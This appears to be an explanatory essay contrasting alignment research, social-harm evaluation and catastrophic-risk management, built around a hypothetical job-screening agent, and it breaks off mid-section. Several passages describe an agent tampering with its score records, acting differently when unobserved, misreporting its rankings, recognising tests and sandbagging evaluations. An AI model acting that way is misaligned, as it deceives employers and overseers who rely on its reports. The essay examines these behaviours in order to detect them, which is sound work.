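# Alignment research, social-harm evaluation and catastrophic-risk management in AI safety: how they differ and how they affect one another

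## What are the three kinds of work, and where did they come from?

The plainest reading of "AI safety" is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends this reading, counting a research project as part of the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. In practice, few people use the term so broadly, and three rather different kinds of work are called AI safety.

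Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits that their designers or users intend. Social-harm evaluation means measuring the harm that AI systems do to people, groups and institutions, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, abuse or dependence. Catastrophic-risk management means identifying, measuring and preventing AI-related events that could cause mass casualties, vast damage or a lasting loss of human control.

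A hypothetical product helps to distinguish the three kinds of work. Suppose a company releases an agent that employers buy to screen job applicants. An agent is a system built around an AI model that can plan several steps, use software tools and act with little supervision. This one reads CVs, ranks the candidates and writes to them. It can also write and run code, because every employer keeps its records in a different format.

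### What each tries to prevent

Alignment researchers worry about misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. Suppose the company trained the agent to increase its score, the share of shortlisted candidates whom managers go on to interview. The agent could do this by finding better candidates, but also by shortlisting only people who resemble last year's interviewees or, since it can run code, by altering the records used to calculate the score. Misalignment first harms the employer who relies on the agent, then anyone who stands in the way of the unintended goal. Alignment succeeds when a system does what its makers intended, including in new situations and when nobody is checking. An alignment researcher would therefore ask whether the agent is trying to find suitable candidates or only to appear to find them.

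Much everyday alignment work is preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate as better. These ratings are an imperfect measure of what people want. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. For example, a recruiter might mention that she likes a candidate, receive a glowing assessment, and rate it highly.

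Social-harm evaluators start with the applicant, who never chose the agent and may not know that it exists. They ask whom the agent wrongly turns away and what those people can do about it. The agent can cause harm even while doing exactly what the employer bought it to do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues that illustrates the range of social harms: unequal treatment of social groups, hateful output, misinformation, leaks of private data, over-reliance on models, wider economic inequality, and the energy used to train and run the systems. What counts as success varies with the harm, but it must be judged by what happens to people. In this case, success means that qualified applicants from different groups get through, their personal data stays private, and those who are rejected can learn why.

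Catastrophic-risk managers would focus on the thousands of customers who now hold a capable model with permission to run code, and would pay little attention to the CVs. They would ask whether a customer could use the model to attack a power company's computers, or whether the agent itself could gain access that nobody can revoke. Most of the victims would have no connection to the hiring. Success means that such an event does not happen, which is hard to observe, so developers rely on proxies. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protections. These protections, called safeguards, are placed in or around a model and include refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access. A developer's frontier safety framework is its published set of rules on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches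 a threshold. Its system card reports its tests of a model at release. For the hiring agent, catastrophic-risk managers would ask what is the worst thing it makes possible and whether the safeguards are strong enough to prevent it.

### Misuse, misalignment and the overlaps

Misuse means a person using a system to do harm, even if the system works as designed. A customer who gets the hiring agent to write malicious software is misusing it. If the agent, without being asked, breaks into an applicant's private account to complete a file, the fault is misalignment.

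The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lays out Google DeepMind's strategy for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper groups routes to harm by what developers can do about them. The company addresses misuse by testing whether a model is capable of causing harm, then restricting access and tightening security if it is. Its work on misalignment begins with better oversight of what the model is doing. The other two groups are mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes involve no adversary, and ordinary testing should catch most of them. Structural risks are a much bigger group, and each often needs its own remedy. Biased screening would probably count as a mistake or a structural risk, which are both outside the strategy's main focus.

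Misuse and misalignment can both cause catastrophe, and reducing one does not automatically reduce the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that reducing misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because an AI that reliably serves human goals can also serve those of a malicious person.

The three kinds of work overlap, but a company that has checked for one kind of fault has not checked for the others. The agent can follow an employer's instructions exactly and still discriminate, because it learned from the employer's own discriminatory choices how to rank candidates. It can treat every group of users equally and still help any of them build a weapon. Or it can refuse every request about weapons but give its operator a false account of how it ranked the candidates.

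The size of the overlap depends on whose wishes count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written for governments, define alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A biased ranking that the employer likes is aligned with the employer's wishes but misaligned with the norms of a society that forbids discrimination. Judged by those norms, the social-harm evaluator and the alignment researcher are studying the same fault. The definition of alignment research given above is narrower and includes only designers and users.

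The line between social harm and catastrophe is no more stable. The 2025 edition of the same survey covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. Yet they kept fraud, non-consensual sexual images, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, all of which social-harm evaluators also study. Another link between social harm and catastrophe is accumulative risk, the risk that many smaller AI harms wear down institutions until a shock causes collapse.

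### How the work got its names

Alignment research and catastrophic-risk management began as one subject. Well before chatbots, a few writers asked what a machine far more intelligent than people would do. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) traces their argument through Omohundro's work of 2008, Yudkowsky's writing and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument depends mainly on two claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep running, gather resources and stop anyone from changing its final goal, whatever that goal is. If both hold, a powerful enough machine with a wrong goal endangers everybody,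 so getting the goal right and preventing the catastrophe look like the same job.

In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley made the subject more practical with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts them by where the design went wrong, using an office cleaning robot as its running example.

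The designers may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for finishing its task will knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). The designers may also know the right objective but be unable to check often whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. Learning can also go wrong with a good objective, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration) or carries its office habits into a factory (distributional shift). The hiring agent could fail in the same ways. Altering the interview records is reward hacking, and an agent that learned on office jobs and now ranks welders faces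 a distributional shift.

The paper made "safety" a matter of ordinary engineering failure. Olah (2016), announcing it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". But Amodei and colleagues left privacy, fairness and "abuse", their word for misuse, to others, listing them near the end as related problems whose study they supported. Their distance from social-harm work shows in their remark that systems that simply give people a recommendation, such as speech systems, typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm. A person can lose a string of jobs because of a program's recommendations.

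By then, researchers who studied that sort of recommendation were building their own institutions. The conference now called ACM FAccT grew out of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that had run for over four years. It first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. According to its first press release, organisers expected more than 450 attendees and papers from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. One of the two best-paper awards went to a study of risk prediction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helps staff screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, a decision that can have serious consequences for families.

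Three weeks earlier, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) had opened in New Orleans with a more mixed programme. Its call for papers listed value alignment, human-level AI and "controlling AI" alongside fairness, transparency and the effects of AI on work. AIES's *Panels* page shows that the conference began with a public discussion of superhuman intelligence. The sponsors in AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, as well as IBM's AI research arm and DeepMind's ethics group. The organisers of at least one of the two new venues in 2018 were therefore trying to attract both people who worked on bias and people who worked on superintelligence.

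Meanwhile, the terms were changing meaning. David Krueger, a researcher who was a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, describes the change in two essays. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he describes himself as a long-time member of the community that works on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys the world or causes human extinction. By his account, people in that community took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 and, to gain legitimacy, stretched it to cover such things as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He offers *Concrete Problems* as an example. This worked so well, he says, that they then needed a narrower term, and "AI existential safety" and "AI alignment" came into use.

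*Concrete Problems* supports Krueger's claim about the stretching, but it supports his claim about the motive less clearly. Amodei and colleagues gave a scientific reason for leaving extreme scenarios aside, which is that they can make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. Both reasons may have played a part, and Krueger presents the motive as his own view.

The meaning of "alignment" then changed in the same way, as Krueger describes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT, could do many tasks, but only by continuing a text. A user who wanted a French word had to type a short list of translated words and leave the last translation blank. Alignment techniques taught the model to follow instructions, which made it a product. A problem that many AI researchers had thought silly became central to their field almost overnight, and "alignment"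 came to mean, roughly, getting language models to do what we want.

Krueger thinks this loose usage makes things sound safer than they are. A model may fail because it lacks the ability to do a task, which has nothing to do with its goals. It may also seem aligned when it isn't, and finding out whether it is aligned is a separate and perhaps harder problem, which he calls assurance. Building a tool that behaves as intended (intent alignment) is a much smaller achievement than building an agent that acts on our values without waiting for orders (value alignment). Even a perfectly aligned system may serve a company that cares only about profit or a group that is planning a coup. On this view, an employer who hears that the hiring agent "is aligned" learns only that it seems aligned to the developer.

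Critics outside that community noticed the same drift. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes alignment work in practice as building a product that people will pay for, rather than averting human extinction. In *What is 'AI alignment'?*, Snoswell (2023) applied the word "safety" to concrete issues such as bias, misuse and labour exploitation, and described alignment as a speculative lens that misses them. Krueger, for his part, reports that a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

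In 2023 AI companies began to adopt procedures for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI set out a programme that year for monitoring dangerous capabilities, and Häggström notes that persuasion was one of its four main categories. Other developers followed, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary. Two much-publicised open letters on the dangers of advanced AI also appeared in the spring of 2023. They drew a surge of complaints, most of which made the now-familiar distraction argument, that concern about AI catastrophe takes attention or resources from harms already happening.

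Writers on that dispute usually divide the field into two. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, puts existential risk under "AI safety" and bias, misinformation, privacy and energy use under "AI ethics". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared papers from both sides and found a similar split, with injustice and tangible harms under ethics and anticipated risks from AI capabilities under safety. Two labels are adequate for sorting papers, but they group alignment research with catastrophic-risk management, and the hiring agent shows why the two need to be separated. If the agent alters its interview records, alignment has failed without causing a catastrophe. A customer could also use it to bring down a power grid, which might be catastrophic even though the agent did what its user asked.

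Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the labels for a different reason. They argue that how people define a field affects who reads whom, who works together, and whom governments invite as experts, so a narrow definition of "AI safety" can exclude researchers on bias or privacy. That is a good reason to use the name broadly, but it doesn't settle whether all these researchers can use the same tests.

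The older division of the field into near-term and long-term problems no longer works. Häggström and Krueger both reject it because many researchers now expect very powerful AI within years. Bengio and colleagues find that some risks from frontier AI are already causing documented harm, and they report growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks. The timing column below is therefore a rough guide.

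| Kind of work | Objective | Typical harm | Time of harm | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Systems that pursue what their designers or users intend | The agent alters interview records to raise its score | Now in small ways; potentially graver as systems act more on their own | AI developers and machine-learning researchers |
| Social-harm evaluation | Less harm to people, groups and institutions | The agent turns away qualified applicants from one group | Now, often across many small decisions | Regulators, organisations that use AI, and the people it affects |
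| Catastrophic-risk management | No mass casualties, vast damage or lasting loss of control | A customer uses the agent's code tools to attack a power grid | Mostly ahead, with early signs in cyberattacks | Company leaders and national governments |

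## How does each kind of work judge whether a system is acceptable?

Before the company sells its hiring agent, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. Alignment researchers, social-harm evaluators and catastrophic-risk managers would each ask for different tests, partly because they look for different faults. They also differ over what counts as evidence. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh contrast people who model risk as a probability with people who explain harm by how a society is organised.

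### Alignment: ratings, audits and model internals

Preference training starts with the developer giving the model a prompt and asking a human rater which of two answers is better. For the hiring agent, the prompt might ask for a summary of a CV, and the rater might prefer the summary that mentions a gap in the candidate's work history. After many thousands of these choices, the developer has a set of records, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

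Nobody can rate every answer the model will ever give. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward $r$. To turn two rewards into a prediction, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by giving each answer a strength of $e^r$. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength, which simplifies to:

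$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If both answers have the same reward, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is 1.1 higher, $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, and the probability is 1 divided by 1.33, or about 75%. A difference of 2.2 gives about 90%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probabilities to the choices the raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.29 if the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 75%, and 1.39 if it gave 25%, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

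The developer then trains the original model to write answers that earn high rewards. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

$$r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability before this stage of training. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the model might learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates because no rater saw anything like them.

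An answer can get a high reward without being acceptable. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. If both summaries of a CV are insulting, the rater still has to choose one, and the less insulting summary gets the higher reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the inability to handle ties among the formula's limitations. The formula also assumes that people who prefer A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, which isn't always true. It combines accuracy, helpfulness and safety into one number, and in practice it tends to favour longer answers.

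Ratings also don't show why raters disagree. If three raters in four prefer answer A, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two answers is 1.1, whether the fourth rater was careless or belongs to a group that answer A insults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference data aren't ground truth, because reasonable raters can disagree and a rater may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. Preference training can pass raters' habits on to the model, including prejudice and a taste for flattery.

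For these reasons alignment researchers also examine the model after training. In a behavioural audit, they observe it in situations where it could gain by misbehaving. An auditor might tell the hiring agent that its score is falling, leave the interview records editable, and later ask the agent what it did. She might then repeat the scenario twice, once with a note that staff read the logs and once with a note that nobody does. If the agent alters the records only in the second case, its good behaviour in the first is weak evidence that it is aligned.

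Audits need many scenarios, so developers also use language models to write them and grade the results. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) warn that using one model to evaluate another from the same family can amplify biases and blind spots the two may share.

An audit shows only what the model did in the scenarios that the auditors thought of. Researchers who study model internals try to get around this limit by examining activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They can record the activations while the model makes statements already known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe signals a falsehood when the hiring agent explains its rankings, the researchers have a reason to look more closely but not proof, because the probe may have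 learned to detect something that merely accompanies falsehoods, such as unusual wording. A stronger test is to alter the activations and check whether the agent's answers change as expected. No such method yet gives a full account of a large model's goals, so a judgement that a model is aligned rests on several kinds of incomplete evidence.

### Social harm: from group comparisons to society

The simplest test for discrimination is to compare selection rates. Suppose the hiring agent shortlists 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for employment that US federal agencies set out in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The agent would have had to shortlist 48% of the women to reach 0.8.

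A ratio of 0.75 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. If the agent shortlisted 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, chance could easily have produced the gap. The same rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women would be very hard to explain by chance. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the gap. Rates of 6% and 4.5% also give 0.75, but differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

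Comparing only qualified applicants can change the verdict. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are qualified, and the agent shortlists 60 of the qualified men, 45 of the qualified women and no one else. It has picked 75% of the qualified people in each group, so it satisfies the measure known as equal opportunity, but it still fails the four-fifths rule. The equal opportunity result also depends on how the company decided who was qualified. If it relied on ratings from past managers who underrated women, the equal percentages hide the bias that the evaluator was looking for.

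Weidinger and colleagues divide an evaluation of this sort into four steps: choosing a harm, making it measurable, measuring it, and judging the result. They argue that every step involves values as well as technique. Someone has to decide which harms to look for, whether wrongly rejecting a good candidate is worse than wrongly accepting a bad one, and how large a gap is tolerable.

They also argue that testing a model by itself can't settle whether it is safe, and they propose three layers of evaluation that add more and more context. Misinformation is their example. Tests of the model can show how often it gets facts wrong. Whether anyone believes the errors depends on who is using the model and whether the product labels its content clearly, so evaluators have to study people using it. Whether false beliefs then damage trust in the news depends on such things as fact-checking institutions,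 and evaluators can find that out only by studying society. For the hiring agent, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | A question about the hiring agent | Some suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model and its parts | Does the ranking change when only the name on a CV changes? | Benchmarks, human rating of outputs, adversarial testing |
| Human interaction: people using it | Do recruiters notice a bad ranking and overrule it? | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use |
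| Systemic impact: society, the economy and the environment | If most employers in a city buy the agent, do the same people get turned away everywhere? | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations |

Evaluators can work through the layers in any order. A harm that is hard to see in one layer can be obvious in another. For example, a small bias may look like noise in one employer's records but add up to a large effect across a city.

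When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2023, evaluators had done much more of the first kind of work than of the other two, but even that work had gaps. The 83 evaluations they found of how models represent social groups didn't cover age, religion, nationality or social class. Three-quarters of all the evaluations they found dealt with text, four evaluations with audio and none with video.

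One reason for the imbalance is that a developer can test a model before anyone knows how customers will use it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, separate such "base-level" tests from studies of people and society, and list seven subjects for them: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Measuring bias in a model's outputs is base-level work, while linking that bias to systemic discrimination requires studying what happens after deployment. The developer of the hiring agent could run the name-swapping test in an afternoon, but finding out what happens to the job market would require the cooperation of many employers and probably years of records.

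The layers are also useful outside social-harm evaluation. Weidinger and colleagues apply them to dangerous biological information. Evaluators can test whether a model produces it, study how hard it is for people to use it for harm, and model how a new biological hazard might spread. Catastrophic-risk managers have built a whole method around the difficulties people face in using such information for harm.

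### Catastrophic risk: threat models, thresholds and uplift trials

Managing a catastrophic risk starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a disaster, how they would do it, and which steps AI could make easier. Researchers have closely studied the case of a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus. The novice has to find the right information, obtain materials and succeed at difficult laboratory work. An AI model that supplies only information adds a lot of danger if most people fail because they can't work out what to do, but little if the laboratory work is what stops them.

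The developer then sets a capability threshold for that threat. One threshold at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concerns helping people with a basic scientific or technical background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To see whether a model has reached such a threshold, researchers can run an uplift trial. They give one group the model and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and measure the uplift, which is the difference between what the two groups achieve.

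According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), Anthropic tested in 2024 whether Claude helped people with basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that it did. In a later trial, it gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, without the usual protections scored higher and made fewer errors that the expert graders considered important. A real attempt would also have required practical skill, materials and persistence, but Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people making such an attempt.

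Anthropic therefore acted because it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, without proof that it was. A social-harm evaluator who compares shortlisting rates usually has to demonstrate a gap before anyone acts. The difference makes sense if the possible loss is enormous and irreversible, but it also means that a weak study can trigger stronger protections. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, for example 8 to 10 participants.

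The largest public trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to teach themselves tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol or teacher, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

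The main outcome was completing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes and that isn't known to cause disease. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it.

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is too few to show whether AI helped or hindered them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

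Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial. They estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit is still possible.

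The models helped little, even though they already beat most experts on written biology tests. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, which fits with participants in both groups rating YouTube as the most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after reviewing the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 12 of them went on to succeed. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempts and another four used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of 29 is 41%. The original coding had counted 56 of the 60 as asking for the right materials, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

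Rodriguez and colleagues attribute some of these failures to bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They acknowledge that people who chose the wrong DNA might have failed at the lab work anyway. Their finding still matters for the threat model, because if bad advice was limiting novices, better models will remove that limit. Manual skill may take longer to acquire, however much the model knows.

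Models already make novices more accurate at biology problems done on a computer, where manual skill doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of questions with an expert comparison, novices with AI did better than experts without it. Both this study and the laboratory trial used models from around mid-2025, so the choice of task probably explains much of the difference between their results.

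A risk manager still needs a good deal of judgement to turn such results into a view about the risk of disaster. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with a strong record in forecasting. The median predictions were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The researchers also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled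 their original estimate of the risk.

Trials like this are also slow. According to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which AI companies launched four new frontier models. The co-author proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quick tests that companies run before each release give useful information.

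### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil used safety cases long before AI developers adopted them. The argument starts with a main claim, for example that selling the hiring agent won't noticeably raise the chance of a successful attack on a power grid. Its writers break this claim into smaller ones until they reach claims that a test could support.

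For an AI model, the smaller claims usually rest on one of three arguments: the model can't do the harmful thing, it could but the safeguards would stop it, or it could but wouldn't try. Capability tests and uplift trials support the claim that it can't. Testers check the claim about safeguards by attacking them and seeing what gets through. The claim that the model wouldn't try depends on alignment research, and for misuse it requires the model to refuse a user who asks for help causing harm.

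Writing the argument down makes its weak parts easier to find. Suppose a developer cited Hong and colleagues to show that its latest model can't help novices make a virus. A reviewer could reply that the trial used older models, supplied all the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main laboratory techniques. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The co-author writing for METR adds that testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

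### Averages and rare disasters

A shortlisting rate is an average, and a few hundred cases are enough to estimate it reasonably well. If the hiring agent shortlists 60% of 300 men, the true rate is probably within six percentage points of that. A sample of 300 is much less informative about rare events.

Suppose testers ask the agent 300 times to write code for attacking a power company, and it refuses every time. Call it a failure if the agent complies, and let $p$ be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 of them is:

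$$(1 - p)^{300}$$

If an agent fails 1% of the time, its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, a perfect record in 300 trials still allows a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million comparable uses. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that the agent fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

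Even that calculation favors the developer, because it assumes that the trials are independent and that the tested uses are comparable to real ones. Three hundred rewordings of one request give less information than 300 unrelated requests. Attackers also keep changing a request until something works, then tell others, so they don't behave like a random sample of users. Safeguards can also fail together. Two filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other.

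The same difficulty affects uplift trials, which compare average success. Five people in Hong and colleagues' trial completed all three core tasks with only the internet. Someone planning an attack may be more like those five than like the typical participant, and may have far longer than the trial's eight weeks. That is a good reason to measure partial progress as well as final success. A model that gets many more people to the last difficult step is worth worrying about before anyone completes that step.

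Social-harm evaluators sometimes face rare events too, such as a model that reveals one person's medical records. Alignment researchers have to consider both average behavior and rare failures. Preference training improves a model's answers on average, but an agent might follow instructions in thousands of routine tasks and alter its records only when the stakes are unusually high, which evaluators would miss if they looked only at its average rating.

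### What a passed test leaves open

More trials don't help if a test isn't valid, that is, if it doesn't measure what people take it to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test for harmful stereotypes that looked at which words a model associates with each other. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a bad score for harmless associations.

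In every kind of safety work, results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, may not carry over to real use. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet models of that generation barely helped novices in the laboratory. The virology questions came from experts, who know the right terms and can spot a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. Likewise, a hiring agent that scores well on a bias benchmark may still treat applicants unequally when it processes real CVs with gaps, odd formats and foreign qualifications.

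User studies resemble real use more closely, but their results depend on the users as well as the model. Two-fifths of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often did better than novices using them. A low score for people with AI can therefore mean that the model is weak or that people haven't yet learned to use it. Recruiters who know that researchers are watching may also check the hiring agent's rankings more carefully than usual.

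Capability tests show what a model did with the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave it. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because someone with better tools may get more out of it. Nor does a success show that anyone will use the ability for harm, or that it works outside the test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent test in which OpenAI's model had to carry out laboratory work with little help from people. The work was simulated, and the three organisms were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Those precautions are sensible, but they mean the test doesn't fully reproduce the threat. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model had to predict the results of 21 experiments from seven academics. Because the results were unpublished, the model couldn't have read the answers.

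A model can recognise that it is taking a test even when the answers are kept secret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Tests often have a tidy scenario, an obvious temptation and a made-up company, and a model may have learned to behave its best when it sees such signs, without any elaborate scheme.

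A model's ability to recognise tests weakens all three kinds of evidence. In an alignment audit, the hiring agent might leave the interview records alone because the scenario looks artificial. In a bias test, it might notice that two CVs differ only in the name and rank them equally, then treat ordinary applicants differently. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model can deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer would then think the model was below a threshold it had already passed. Running more trials doesn't make these results more trustworthy, because the model may recognise every trial as a test.

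Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building scenarios from real files and real working conditions. Researchers who study internals can look for activations that appear when a model treats something as a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. The most direct remedy is to watch what the model does in ordinary use, which Weidinger and colleagues already recommend for social harms, but that evidence arrives only after release. An employer who discovers a biased shortlist can still go back to the rejected applicants. The co-author writing for METR accepts some testing after release where a company can still tighten its safeguards and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. The co-author says this reasoning fails for a release the company can't reverse.

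## How separate are the researchers?

Researchers in all three kinds of work face the same problems with testing. They could work on these problems together, but only if they know each other's research. Two recent studies have tried to measure how well they know it. Both studies sort papers under the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics".

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

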